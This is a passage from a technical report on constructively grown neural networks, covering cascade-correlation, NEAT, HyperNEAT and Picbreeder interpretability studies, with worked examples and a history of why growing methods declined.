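Here Vₚ is the candidate's output for training pattern p, and Eₚₒ is the remaining error at output o on that pattern. V̄ and Ēₒ are their averages over all patterns. S is large if the candidate's output is high where the error is high and low where the error is low, or consistently the reverse. The bars around the inner sum discard its sign because the readout can give the unit a positive or negative weight. One unit can therefore reduce errors of opposite sign at two outputs.

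Despite the method's name, S is a covariance, because it leaves out the division that would make it a correlation. Fahlman and Lebiere tried a true correlation first and found that the covariance usually worked better. To increase S, the algorithm follows its slope with respect to each incoming weight wᵢ:

∂S/∂wᵢ = Σₚ,ₒ σₒ (Eₚₒ − Ēₒ) f′ₚ Iᵢₚ

In this formula, σₒ is the sign of the covariance at output o, f′ₚ is the slope of the candidate's activation function for pattern p, and Iᵢₚ is the input the candidate receives through weight wᵢ. The calculation involves only one layer of weights, so no error signal has to pass backwards through the hidden units.

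A single candidate may get stuck with a poor score, so the algorithm normally trains a pool of them, each with different random starting weights. Fahlman and Lebiere typically used four to eight. The candidates don't affect one another or the network, so they can train in parallel. They can also have different activation functions. When the scores stop improving, the algorithm installs the best candidate and discards the others.

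The algorithm then freezes the winner's incoming weights. It retrains the whole readout, including the weights from the inputs and from older hidden units, and measures the error again. The cycle repeats until the error is acceptable or, in the report's words, "until we give up".

Freezing also saves computation. The hidden units' outputs for each training pattern never change, so a computer with enough memory can store them instead of recalculating them every epoch. Later researchers tested whether freezing was otherwise the right choice.

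### Exclusive-or by hand

Exclusive-or is small enough to show one full cycle of the algorithm. The targets are now −1 and +1, and the output unit adds up its weighted inputs. Without a hidden unit, the weights that minimise the squared error are all zero, so the output is 0 for every pattern. The table gives the remaining error (output minus target) and the score of a candidate that computes AND, which outputs 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The candidate's average output is ¼, and the average error is 0.

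| x₁ | x₂ | Target | Output | Error | AND | Contribution to S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −¼ × 1 = −¼ |
| 0 | 1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −¼ × −1 = +¼ |
| 1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −¼ × −1 = +¼ |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 1 | ¾ × 1 = +¾ |

The contributions add up to 1, so S = 1. The sum is positive, which means that the candidate is high where the output is too high, and the readout should give it a negative weight. After the algorithm installs the unit and retrains the readout, the network is

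y = −1 + 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 4·AND

This gives −1, +1, +1 and −1, as required.

A candidate unit that copies x₁ scores 0, because the readout already uses x₁ as well as it can. A unit that is on when at least one input is 1 (OR) scores 1, the same as AND, and leads to a different network that works equally well, y = −1 − 2x₁ − 2x₂ + 4·OR. Random starting weights could determine which of the two the algorithm builds. A unit that is on only when exactly one input is 1 scores 2 and would beat both, since it solves the problem on its own. A single unit can do this if its activation function is a bump (a Gaussian) instead of a threshold.

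In this example, adding the AND unit changed the weights on x₁ and x₂ from 0 to 2 and the bias from 0 to −1. The output changed for all four patterns, although the new unit is on for only one of them. By contrast, adding h₂ to the earlier exclusive-or network changed only one of the four answers. With cascade-correlation, an inspector could rely on the old hidden units staying exactly the same, but would have to re-examine the readout after every step.

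### Spirals and parity

Fahlman and Lebiere's main test was the two-spirals problem. The training data are 194 points on a plane that form two interlocking spirals, each winding around the centre three times. The network receives a point's two coordinates and has to determine which spiral the point belongs to. The problem was known to be hard for backpropagation. Alexis Wieland, who proposed it, reported that a modified version of backpropagation took 150,000 to 200,000 epochs. In 1988, Kevin Lang and Michael Witbrock did much better with a network of three hidden layers of five units each, in which every unit received the outputs of all earlier layers.

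With a pool of eight candidates, cascade-correlation solved the problem in all 100 runs and built 15.2 hidden units on average. The table compares its results with Lang and Witbrock's. A connection crossing is one multiplication and one addition, performed when a signal passes through a weight in either direction.

| Method | Hidden units | Epochs | Connection crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 15 | 20,000 | 1.1 billion |
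| Quickprop | 15 | 8,000 | 438 million |
| Cascade-correlation | 12 to 19 | 1,700 on average | 19 million |

The gap is larger in connection crossings than in epochs because cascade-correlation needs no backward pass, runs many of its epochs while the network is still small, and reuses stored outputs. These savings have little to do with moving targets. Cascade-correlation also differs from the other two methods in its connections and in what it trains the hidden units to do. The result therefore shows that the method as a whole was fast on this problem, but not how much training one unit at a time contributed.

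The networks ranged from 12 to 19 units even though every run used the same data, so chance alone made some about 50% larger than others. An auditor who had studied one network could not assume that the next run would produce the same units, or even the same number of them.

Each growth step also adds more weights than the one before. On the two-spirals problem, the first hidden unit has three incoming weights, counting the bias, and the fifteenth has 17, because it also receives the outputs of the 14 earlier units. A network with 15 hidden units has 150 frozen weights and 18 weights in its readout. Each new unit effectively adds a layer, so later units can depend on long chains of earlier ones. Baluja and Fahlman (1994) tried to make the networks shallower in *Reducing Network Depth in the Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture*.

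Cascade-correlation built very small networks on parity problems. Fahlman and Lebiere ran five trials for each number of inputs and got their best results with Gaussian hidden units.

| Inputs | Training patterns | Hidden units | Average epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 24 |
| 4 | 16 | 2 | 66 |
| 6 | 64 | 3 | 161 |
| 8 | 256 | 4 to 5 | 357 |

For eight inputs, others had reported that backpropagation needed about 2,000 epochs to train a network with 16 hidden units. Quickprop needed only about 86 epochs with 16 units. Cascade-correlation needed more epochs than quickprop here, but its network was smaller. Fahlman and Lebiere left the quickprop figure out of the conference version of their paper.

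They also tested the networks on patterns left out of training. Four networks trained on half of the 1,024 possible ten-input patterns got between 1.8% and 6.2% of the rest wrong. After training on a quarter, the error was between 6.4% and 14.4%. Changing any one input reverses the correct answer in parity, so a method that copies the answer of the most similar training pattern would get nearly everything wrong. The Gaussian units probably helped, since the exclusive-or example suggests they suit parity well.

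Fahlman and Lebiere also recommended their method for adding new information to a trained network, though they reported no experiment on this. They argued that frozen units would remain available during later training, and that if training on new examples disturbed the output weights, retraining on the original problem would quickly restore them.

Reed and Marks caution that two-spirals is unlike most real problems. They also say that the new unit is not necessarily the most useful one, because maximising S is not the same as minimising the error. They warn that the method can overfit, and suggest pruning the finished network because it is rarely the smallest that would work. Lutz Prechelt later compared variants of the method on a much wider range of problems. Fahlman notes in the later slides that the work was done on a single-core workstation from 1988 and never used datasets of the size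 now common in deep learning.

### Splitting units and adding local ones

Another way to add a unit is to divide one that already exists. Stephen Hanson's "meiosis networks" of 1990 gave each weight an average and a spread, and drew a new random value from that distribution each time the network used the weight. The spread grew when training kept making large changes to the weight. If a unit's spreads were large compared with its averages, the algorithm replaced it with two units, one on either side of the old position. In *Node Splitting*, Wynne-Jones found two faults in this method. Noise alone could make a useless unit with weights near zero keep splitting forever. The method also ignored correlations between the changes in different weights, so it could put the two new units in the wrong places.

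Wynne-Jones's algorithm trains a small network until it stops improving, freezes it, and calculates how each training pattern would change each unit's weights. For some units, these changes point in opposite directions along one line. Some patterns can pull a unit's boundary clockwise, for example, while others pull it anticlockwise. The algorithm splits such a unit in two along that line and gives each new unit half of the old outgoing weight. This disturbs the network very little, and FlowGenesis uses nearly the same arrangement today.

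Splitting a unit in two gave promising early results, but it often failed to improve on the small network it started from. Wynne-Jones's explanation is that an ordinary unit's boundary runs across the entire input space, so bending it to correct mistakes in one region often causes more mistakes elsewhere. Further training then moves the two new units back to where the old one was. To test this, Wynne-Jones tried splitting in a model made of Gaussian bumps, each of which responds only to inputs near its centre, and it worked on every simple problem tried. The result is suggestive but not conclusive, because the second model also had a different task, describing how the data were distributed instead of classifying them.

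Local units of this kind also allow a network to grow in response to individual examples. John Platt's 1991 resource-allocating network adds a bump when a new example is far from all the existing bumps and the network's output for it is badly wrong. The algorithm centres the bump on the example and sets its outgoing weight to cancel the error. Otherwise, it adjusts the existing weights. Bernd Fritzke's growing networks of the mid-1990s keep a running total of the error near each unit and regularly insert a new unit where the total is highest. In both cases, a new unit has little effect on the outputs for distant inputs, which makes it much easier to tell what each growth step changed. However, the number of bumps needed to cover the input space can rise steeply with the number of input variables.

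## How did evolutionary methods grow a network's structure?

Constructive algorithms place each new unit by a fixed rule. Cascade-correlation, for example, connects every new unit to all the inputs and all the earlier hidden units, so it never tries a unit connected to only some of them. Topology evolution instead makes random changes to the units and connections of many networks, tests them all, and builds the next generation from those that did best.

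### Why leave structure to chance?

Gradient descent can adjust a weight because a slightly larger weight changes the loss slightly. But a connection either exists or doesn't, so there is no slope to follow from one structure to the next. Yao's 1999 review, *Evolving Artificial Neural Networks*, describes the possible structures as a landscape whose height is the performance each can reach. The landscape is unbounded, since one can always add another unit. It is also deceptive, because similar structures may perform very differently and very different ones may perform about equally well. Height is also hard to measure, because a structure has no performance until it has weights, and the result depends on how one finds them.

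A method that always takes the best-looking next step can get stuck at a structure that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall. Peter Angeline and colleagues criticized constructive algorithms for this and for exploring only a restricted set of structures. But allowing every structure creates more options to search. According to *Beyond Neuron Addition*, a page of The Growing Wiki, the number of possible growth steps rises with the square of the network's size, so some recent methods use gradients to narrow the choice.

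An evolutionary algorithm needs only a score for each network, called its fitness, and a description of the network that it can copy and alter, called a genome. The score doesn't have to be smooth, and could be the number of seconds a robot stays upright. A simple genome is a table of ones and zeros with a row and a column for every unit, where a one marks a connection. Yao points out that this scales badly, since five units need 25 entries and a thousand need a million. Frédéric Gruau's cellular encoding instead stores instructions for building the network from a single cell through cell division.

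### Two identical parents, two broken children

Evolutionary algorithms produce new genomes by mutation, which alters one parent, and by crossover, which combines two. Crossover goes wrong easily in neural networks because the order of the hidden units is arbitrary. The exclusive-or network from the start of this report has two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, with outgoing weights of 1 and −2. Listing h₂ first changes the genome but not the function. Suppose that crossover takes the first unit from one parent and the second from the other:

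| Network | First unit (outgoing weight) | Second unit (outgoing weight) | Outputs for 00, 01, 10, 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | h₁ (1) | h₂ (−2) | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Parent B | h₂ (−2) | h₁ (1) | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| One child | h₁ (1) | h₁ (1) | 0, 2, 2, 4 |
| The other child | h₂ (−2) | h₂ (−2) | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Both parents do the task perfectly, but crossing them produces two useless children. (For the input 11, the ReLU in the output unit turns the second child's weighted sum of −4 into 0.) This is the competing conventions problem, also known as the permutation problem. A layer of n units can be ordered in n! ways, or 6 for three units and more than 3.6 million for ten. The problem gets worse when structure evolves too, because two networks may then do the same job with different numbers of units.

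Researchers disagreed about how much this problem matters. Yao cites Peter Hancock's finding that it might be less severe than supposed, because more orders also mean more ways to solve the task. Others avoided it by giving up crossover, as Yao and Yong Liu did in EPNet, published in 1997. EPNet partially trains each network, passes the trained weights on to its offspring, and tries deleting units and connections before adding any.

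### How NEAT grows a network

NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) keeps crossover and solves the matching problem by recording where each connection came from. In *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*, Stanley and Miikkulainen (2002) start with a population of networks that have no hidden units and differ only in their weights. Every input connects directly to every output. The genome lists each connection with the two units it joins, its weight, whether it is on or off, and an innovation number.

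Most mutations change weights. Two kinds change the structure:

- *Add a connection.* NEAT joins two unconnected units with a random weight.
- *Add a node.* NEAT switches off an existing connection and puts a new unit in its place. The connection into the new unit has a weight of 1, and the connection out of it has the old connection's weight.

The weights in the second case are meant to disturb the network as little as possible, but the growth is not quite function-preserving. If the old connection had a weight of 0.5, an input of 1 used to contribute 0.5 to the next unit and now contributes about 0.496. An input of 0 used to contribute nothing and now contributes 0.25, because NEAT's activation function turns 0 into 0.5.

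Each new connection gets a permanent number, the next from a counter shared by the whole population. If the same mutation happens twice in one generation, both copies get the same number. Connections with the same number therefore have the same origin, even if their weights have changed since, so crossover can match them without analysing what either network does.

For example, two networks, A and B, descend from an ancestor with inputs x₁ and x₂, a bias input and an output y. A mutation in that ancestor had replaced the connection from x₁ to y with a hidden unit h. A and B have since gained one more connection each, and A has the higher fitness.

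| Innovation number | Connection | Weight in A | Weight in B | Weight in the child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ → y | 0.5 (off) | 0.5 (off) | 0.5 (off) |
| 2 | x₂ → y | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | bias → y | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| 4 | x₁ → h | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 5 | h → y | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | x₂ → h | −0.7 | none | −0.7 |
| 7 | bias → h | none | 0.2 | none |

Where the numbers match, the child inherits the weight from either parent at random. Where they don't, it inherits the structure of the fitter parent, so it gets connection 6 but not connection 7. A connection that is off in either parent has a 75% chance of being off in the child. The child has no duplicated or missing parts, but it combines A's weight into h with B's weight out of h, and the two may not work well together.

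As a by-product, the innovation numbers let an inspector identify exactly which connections a network has gained since an already examined ancestor. But they don't show what the new connections do, and the weights of the older ones keep mutating.

### Species as shelters

The same numbers tell NEAT how closely two networks are related. Its compatibility distance is

δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W̄

D is the number of disjoint connections, which appear in only one network but have numbers within the other's range, like connection 6 above. E is the number of excess connections, whose numbers lie beyond that range, like connection 7. W̄ is the average difference between matching weights. N is the size of the larger genome, but Stanley and Miikkulainen allow N = 1 if both genomes have fewer than 20 connections. In most of their experiments, c₁ and c₂ were 1 and c₃ was 0.4. The matching weights of A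 and B differ by 0.5 on average, so with N = 1, δ = 1 + 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 2.2.

Networks belong to the same species if their distance is below a threshold, usually 3.0. One more new connection in B would raise its distance from A to 3.2 and could put it in a species of its own.

Networks then compete mostly within their species. Under fitness sharing, NEAT divides each network's fitness by the number of networks in its species, then allocates offspring to each species in proportion to the sum of these adjusted values. Suppose an old species has 50 networks with a fitness of 10 each, and a new species has two with a fitness of 8 each. The adjusted totals are 10 and 8, so the new species gets about 23 of the next 52 offspring. Without sharing, the totals would be 500 and 16, and it would get one or two. This protection is temporary, because a species whose best fitness has not improved for 15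 generations can no longer reproduce.

### Balancing two poles

Stanley and Miikkulainen first checked that NEAT could grow a hidden unit when a task requires one. It solved exclusive-or in all 100 runs, after testing 4,755 networks on average. The smallest possible solution has one hidden unit. NEAT found it in 22 runs, and its solutions had 2.35 hidden units on average.

The main test was to balance two poles, one a metre long and the other ten centimetres, on a moving cart. The network had to keep both up for 100,000 time steps, or about half an hour of simulated time. In the easier version it received the positions and velocities of the cart and poles, but in the harder version it received only the positions, so it needed loops in its connections to work out which way they were moving. The harder version also required it to balance the poles from at least 200 of 625 other starting positions.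 The table gives the average number of networks each method tested before finding a solution.

| Method | Structure | With velocities | Without velocities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary programming | Fixed | 307,200 | not reported |
| Conventional neuroevolution | Fixed | 80,000 | not reported |
| SANE | Fixed | 12,600 | not reported |
| Cellular encoding | Evolved | not comparable | 840,000 |
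| ESP | Fixed | 3,800 | 169,466 |
| NEAT | Evolved | 3,600 | 33,184 |

On the easier version, NEAT and ESP were statistically tied, although NEAT's networks had at most four hidden units and ESP's had ten. On the harder version, NEAT was five times as fast. Nearly all of that gap came from ESP getting stuck and having to restart about four times per solution, which never happened to NEAT. Stanley and Miikkulainen credit NEAT's use of species, which let it explore several structures at once. Evolving structure was not enough by itself, since cellular encoding also did that and was the slowest of the three.

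They then removed parts of NEAT and ran it on the easier version again:

| Version | Runs | Networks tested per solution | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth: ten hidden units throughout | 20 | 30,239 | 80% |
| No species, random starting structures | 20 | 25,600 | 25% |
| Random starting structures | 20 | 23,033 | 5% |
| No crossover | 120 | 5,557 | 0% |
| Full NEAT | 120 | 3,600 | 0% |

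The averages leave out failed runs, so the figure for the version without growth comes from only four successful runs. That version's results show that the rest of NEAT works poorly without growth, but not that a fixed structure is unsuited to the task, because ESP, which used ten fixed hidden units, did almost as well as full NEAT.

The evidence on species is also less direct than it looks in the table. Stanley and Miikkulainen could not remove species and keep the minimal start, because no new structure would survive and every network would stay minimal. They started the version without species from random structures instead, so the fair comparison is with the row below it. Removing species raised the failures from one run in 20 to five in 20, which is suggestive but not conclusive with so few runs. Crossover, the operation that innovation numbers made possible, mattered least of the parts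 they removed, but it still reduced the number of tests by about a third.

### New structure needs time

Species are needed because a growth step usually makes the network worse. A new connection has a random weight, and a new unit applies a nonlinear function to a signal that used to pass straight through. Small networks also improve faster than large ones. A network that has just grown therefore tends to lose to its unchanged relatives, even if the new part would later prove essential.

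In one run that Stanley and Miikkulainen describe, the decisive changes came late. In generation 21, a mutation linked the angle of the long pole to a hidden unit that had previously received only the cart's position, and the fitness of that species jumped. Another species soon made a different useful link, between the short pole's velocity and the long pole's angle. In generation 28, this second species added the cart's position to the comparison, and one more round of weight changes solved the task. The winning species was 11 generations old and made up 38 of the 150 networks. Most of the species that had fallen behind were still in the population.

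This complicates auditing in increments. An inspector who tests each growth step immediately and rejects any that lowers performance will discard much of the structure that would have become useful. Waiting gives the new part time to become useful, but other weights change in the meantime, so the test no longer isolates the addition. Cascade-correlation handles this more neatly by training a new unit before connecting it, but it can do so only because it can use gradients to guide what the unit learns.

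### After NEAT

A genome that lists every connection becomes unwieldy for a large network. HyperNEAT therefore evolves a small network that generates a large one. The units of the large network have positions in space, and the small network, a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), takes the positions of two units and returns the weight between them. The CPPN can produce symmetrical or repeating patterns of connections, and it can generate weights for a finer grid of units without further evolution. *A Hypercube-Based Encoding for Evolving Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Stanley, D'Ambrosio and Gauci, 2009) tested HyperNEAT on visual discrimination and food gathering, and some of the resulting networks had more than eight million connections. The CPPN may be easy to examine, but a single mutation in it can change any number of those connections at once.

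Real and colleagues (2017), in *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers*, applied evolution to image recognition, an early example of what became neural architecture search. Mutations changed the structure and backpropagation trained the weights. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the best evolved network got 94.6% right, while a leading hand-designed network got 96.0%. The evolved network was much smaller, with 5.4 million parameters against 36.5 million, but the search used about 4 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the evolved network got 77.0% and the hand-designed one 80.0%, and the evolved network was slightly larger.

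NEAT is still used for small control problems. *NEAT and HyperNEAT based Design for Soft Actuator Controllers* (2025) uses both methods to design controllers for the flexible moving parts of soft robots. Other work from 2025 and 2026 studies the internal organisation of networks that people evolved years ago.

### Are evolved networks easier to read?

Some of the networks NEAT evolved are readable. One of its solutions to the harder pole problem has a single hidden unit with a loop back to itself, and Stanley and Miikkulainen could tell that this unit detects whether the poles are falling towards each other or apart. In all the solutions, the direct connections from the same two inputs were negative and those from the other two were positive. But these networks had at most two hidden units, and almost any method would produce readable networks at that size.

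Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. Each picture was the output of a CPPN that turned a pixel's position into a colour. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and a variant of NEAT produced the next generation. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues converted a Picbreeder network that draws a skull to ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull.

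The two pictures look identical, but the networks that draw them are very different inside. In the evolved network, symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to the shape of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. Changing one weight opens the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. The trained copy is a patchwork that becomes symmetrical only in the output layer, and changing its weights distorts the picture. Looking at combinations of units did not reveal a hidden order in the copy.

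Kenneth Stanley, who co-invented NEAT, and his co-authors warn in the paper that the human visitors may have mattered more than the algorithm. The visitors had no fixed goal and kept whatever they found interesting, and the skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like a face. AI developers, by contrast, normally train towards a fixed target. When Brian Woolley and Stanley did the same with NEAT in 2011, using Picbreeder images as the targets and with nobody choosing along the way, the networks came out with far more units and connections than the originals.

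Experiments on modularity support the same conclusion. A modular network has groups of units with many connections inside each group and few between them, which would give an inspector natural boundaries. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2012), networks became more modular when each connection was penalized, and they also performed better and adapted faster to new tasks. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015), Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues found that without such a penalty, networks did not become hierarchical even when the task was. So selection for performance alone doesn't reliably produce clearly separated parts, though a simple extra pressure can. Modular networks don't always perform best, however. In simulations that let the learning algorithm evolve along with the structure, non-modular networks performed better.

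Small training steps may also be safer when a network's internal structure is orderly. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) built a network by hand that computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so that a single later weight sets the slope on both sides of zero. They repeatedly trained it to lower the slope from 1 to 0.25 and raise it again, using only examples with positive x, and then tested it on negative x. When the slope changed in one jump, the network partly forgot the right answers for negative x. With five or more intermediate targets, it mostly kept them. Networks that had learned |x| by ordinary training forgot much more, and smaller steps did not help them. The hand-built network lost its advantage when the new target was a saw-tooth wave, which doesn't fit the symmetry of |x|.

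The Picbreeder networks behaved similarly. When Lehman and Stanley trained them to change one region of a picture, such as opening and then closing the skull's mouth, the rest of the picture survived far better than in networks trained from scratch. Training on an X painted on one side of the skull damaged both kinds of network. Gradient training can also produce some of this resistance. Penalising asymmetry during the initial training on a butterfly picture cut later forgetting by 47%.

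Lehman and Stanley also enlarged the evolved networks by adding spare units to every layer, with outgoing weights near zero. Although this barely changed the pictures at first, the more units they added, the more the network forgot in later training, on every picture they tried. Their explanation is that training turned the spare units into new features that did not follow the network's existing organisation.

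## Why did growing networks fall out of use?

Most constructive algorithms never had many users. Prechelt's *Investigation of the CasCor Family of Learning Algorithms* (1996) names cascade-correlation as the notable exception, with many applications and support in most of the larger neural network simulators. But Abreu's *Automated Architecture Design for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports, based on what Fahlman and his doctoral student Dean Alderucci said, that research on it had been inactive for more than twenty years. It survived in a few niches, such as simulations of psychological development, a use described in *Converting Cascade-Correlation Neural Nets into Probabilistic Generative Models* (2017).

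The decline therefore dates from the 1990s. Graphics processors and residual connections, two popular explanations, changed neural network training more than ten years later, so they may explain why growing methods didn't come back, but not why researchers first left them. Some explanations count against growing itself, while others show only that something else became more attractive.

### Prechelt's comparison

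The strongest early test used 14 practical tasks, such as medical diagnosis. Prechelt split each task's data into training and test sets in three different ways, giving 42 datasets, and completed 8,524 runs of six variants of cascade-correlation. The variants differed mainly in whether each new unit received the outputs of earlier hidden units (cascading) or all the hidden units sat side by side in one layer. They also differed in whether candidates were trained to maximise the covariance S or to reduce the error directly, and in whether the algorithm used validation data, held back from training, in choosing the best candidate.

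Researchers already disagreed about cascading. Sjøgaard had found in 1991 that it made results on new data worse, but on a single artificial problem. Yeung found almost no difference on several problems, and Fahlman thought that cascading was important for some problems and harmless for the rest. Prechelt compared the average test errors on each dataset:

| Comparison (A against B) | A better | B better | No significant difference |
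|---|---|---|---|
| One layer against cascading, both reducing the error directly | 10 | 6 | 26 |
| One layer, reducing the error directly, against original cascade-correlation | 12 | 11 | 19 |
| Covariance against direct error reduction, both cascading | 12 | 6 | 24 |
| Choosing candidates with validation data against without, both cascading | 2 | 6 | 34 |

Prechelt counted a difference as significant at the 10% level, so about four of every 42 comparisons would show one by chance. The first row is therefore weak evidence against cascading, and the original method did about as well as the one-layer variant. The study does show that the most distinctive part of cascade-correlation's structure usually made no difference. It can't show that growing a network is worse than training one of fixed size, because Prechelt compared six growing variants and no fixed network.

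The sizes of the finished networks were more damaging. These are the numbers of hidden units on one dataset from each of four tasks:

| Task | One layer: average (range) | Cascading: average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Building | 19 (0–92) | 4 (0–16) |
| Cancer | 16 (3–43) | 15 (3–54) |
| Soybean | 25 (11–39) | 32 (13–43) |
| Thyroid | 48 (15–59) | 23 (2–56) |

Prechelt took this spread as a sign that neither algorithm could reliably produce the "right" network. A cascaded network should need fewer units because each has more connections, but on the soybean data it used more. Alternatively, there may have been no single right size, and networks of quite different sizes may have performed about equally well. Either way, the size depended heavily on chance, as it had on the two-spirals problem.

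The algorithms didn't remove the guesswork either. Prechelt found all six variants very sensitive to the rules for when to stop training a candidate or the readout. Fahlman's rule stopped candidates after 12 epochs without progress, which was too soon for many real datasets, so Prechelt waited 40. According to Abreu, Yang and Honavar found in 1998 that cascade-correlation was ten to a hundred times faster than backpropagation and built much smaller networks with only slightly lower accuracy. But it had many settings, and finding good ones took exploratory runs that used up some of the time saved.

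### Overfitting and greed

In *On the Origin of Deep Learning*, Wang and Raj (2017) offer two conjectures about why constructive algorithms fell out of use. One is that they tend to overfit, meaning they learn accidental patterns in the training data that don't hold for new examples. Cascade-correlation had this reputation. *Efficient Prediction of DNA-Binding Proteins Using Machine Learning* (2012) describes its potential for overfitting as extreme, and *An Evolving Cascade Neural Network Technique for Cleaning Sleep Electroencephalograms* links the problem to noisy inputs, because the standard method treats every input as relevant.

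A plausible mechanism is that each new unit trains on the error that earlier units left behind, and once those units have captured the real pattern, much of that error is noise. Prechelt saw candidate units overfit badly even before the first hidden unit was in place. On a glass-identification task, their scores rose on the training data while falling on the validation data. The published versions of the algorithm had no protection against this, so Prechelt added early stopping, which ends training when validation results get worse and restores the best weights so far.

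However, Abreu cites a 1993 study by Littmann and Ritter in which cascaded networks learned from small datasets with less risk of overfitting than broad, shallow networks with the same number of units. Fixed-size networks also overfit, and early stopping helps both kinds. Overfitting was therefore a good reason to improve the growing algorithms, but not to prefer a fixed size.

Wang and Raj's other conjecture is that most of these methods are greedy: as Angeline and colleagues had also objected, always taking the best-looking next step can miss the best network. The exclusive-or example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network must decide whether a picture contains exactly one of two objects, a cup and a spoon, and has no unit that detects either. All four combinations are equally common. As before, the output starts at 0, so the error is +1 for pictures with neither object or both, and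 −1 for pictures with just one. A candidate that detects cups scores

S = |−½(+1) − ½(−1) + ½(−1) + ½(+1)| = 0

The terms stand for pictures with neither object, only a spoon, only a cup, and both. A spoon detector also scores 0. The score gives cascade-correlation no basis for installing either detector, although adding a single AND unit to the two would complete the solution. End-to-end training can develop all three together, because the error signal passes back through the AND unit to the detectors.

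This objection counts against the method, at least where a new part must be useful by itself before it is frozen. How often it matters in practice is less clear, because a candidate may learn some other feature that helps a little straight away, and using a pool of candidates makes this more likely.

### A bad decade for neural networks

Constructive algorithms also fell out of use because neural networks as a whole lost popularity in the 1990s. *Comparison of Training Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2015) attributes that decline to the amount of computation they required and to poor results on new data. Support vector machines, which separate two classes by the boundary with the widest possible margin, became a popular alternative. Their training can't get stuck in an inferior local solution, so two people who use the same data and settings get the same classifier. Boosting, another rival,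 adds simple classifiers one at a time and leaves the earlier ones fixed, so stepwise construction was still doing well in other methods as its use in neural networks declined.

People joked at the time that a paper was less likely to be accepted at NIPS, the Neural Information Processing Systems conference, if its title included "neural networks". In an interview (Galanos and Hinton, 2024), Hinton recalls that people widely assumed such networks would get trapped in local optima, where every small change to the weights makes the result worse. People believed this for many years without checking whether training really stopped at local optima.

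The timing fits the decline of constructive algorithms better than the timing of any later development does. But the link is an inference, because these recollections concern neural networks in general. If it is right, growing methods went out of fashion along with the fixed networks they were meant to improve on, and this episode doesn't show that growing was the weaker approach.

### The right size stopped mattering

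When neural networks returned, the problem that constructive algorithms were designed to solve had become less pressing. Prechelt's paper lists three ways to keep a network from overfitting: grow it from a small start, prune it from a large one, or regularise it, which means leaving it large but restricting its weights. Weight decay, a common form of regularisation, adds a penalty to the loss:

L′ = L + λ Σ w²

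The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. A large weight now lowers the total loss only if it reduces the original loss L by more than it adds to the penalty, so a network with many units can still behave like a simpler one. Dropout, which Hinton and colleagues introduced in 2012, switches off a random selection of units for each training example. Units then can't depend on specific other units being active, so they have to learn features that are useful in many combinations.

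Regularisation let developers use a network that was too big and limit its overfitting. AlexNet, the image classifier that made deep learning famous in 2012, had about 60 million weights and trained on 1.2 million labelled images. By the old reasoning, it should have overfitted badly. It used dropout and artificially varied images to limit overfitting, and won the main image recognition contest by a wide margin.

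Constructive algorithms searched for a suitable network size in order to improve accuracy, and regularisation improved accuracy without that search. Abreu fairly objects that this approach is wasteful, because developers pay to train a larger network than the task needs, and dropout alone makes training two to three times longer.

### Layer by layer, and back again

Stepwise training had one more period of success before end-to-end training took over, with the layer-by-layer training that Hinton and colleagues introduced in 2006 and Bengio and colleagues extended in 2007. Hinton describes the procedure in *Boltzmann Machines* (2024), the slides of his Nobel Prize lecture.

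Its building block is a restricted Boltzmann machine. This has a layer of visible units, which hold the data, and a layer of hidden units, with connections only between the two layers. Given an example, the hidden units switch on or off, with probabilities that depend on their inputs. They are then used to reconstruct the example on the visible units, and the hidden units update once more. The weight between visible unit i and hidden unit j changes by

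Δwᵢⱼ = ε (⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩reconstruction)

The angle brackets stand for how often the two units are on together, and ε is the step size. If they are on together for 60% of the real examples but 70% of the reconstructions, the weight falls by 0.1ε. The hidden units gradually become features that the machine can use to rebuild its data.

The first machine's hidden activity then serves as the data for a second machine, and so on up the stack. Unlike cascade-correlation's candidates, these layers don't have to reduce the error on the final task, so a unit could learn to detect cups simply because cups are common in the pictures. At the end, developers add a readout and train the whole network with backpropagation. Hinton reports that this made learning much faster and reduced the number of labelled examples needed. Backpropagation also changes the weights of every layer, so an inspector who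 had approved the layers one by one would have had to start again.

Developers could have skipped that last stage and kept the layers frozen, but early attempts to train each layer directly on the final task gave poor results. *Forward Thinking* (2017) suggests that this is why others used greedy training only to set the starting weights. But in its own experiments, as Abreu summarises them, a network with four hidden layers, each frozen before the next was trained, matched the test accuracy of ordinary training in about 30% less time. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, did better than its conventionally trained counterpart. These results came long after the field had moved on, and Abreu's own runs of the method showed signs of overfitting.

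The revival lasted about six years. According to Hinton's *Transcript of Nobel Prize Lecture* (2024), in 2009 two of his students used layerwise pretraining to beat existing methods for recognising fragments of speech, and Google began using a system based on it in 2012. By then, researchers had found other ways to set the starting weights. In his slides, Hinton compares the stacked machines to an enzyme, which makes a transition possible and is then no longer needed.

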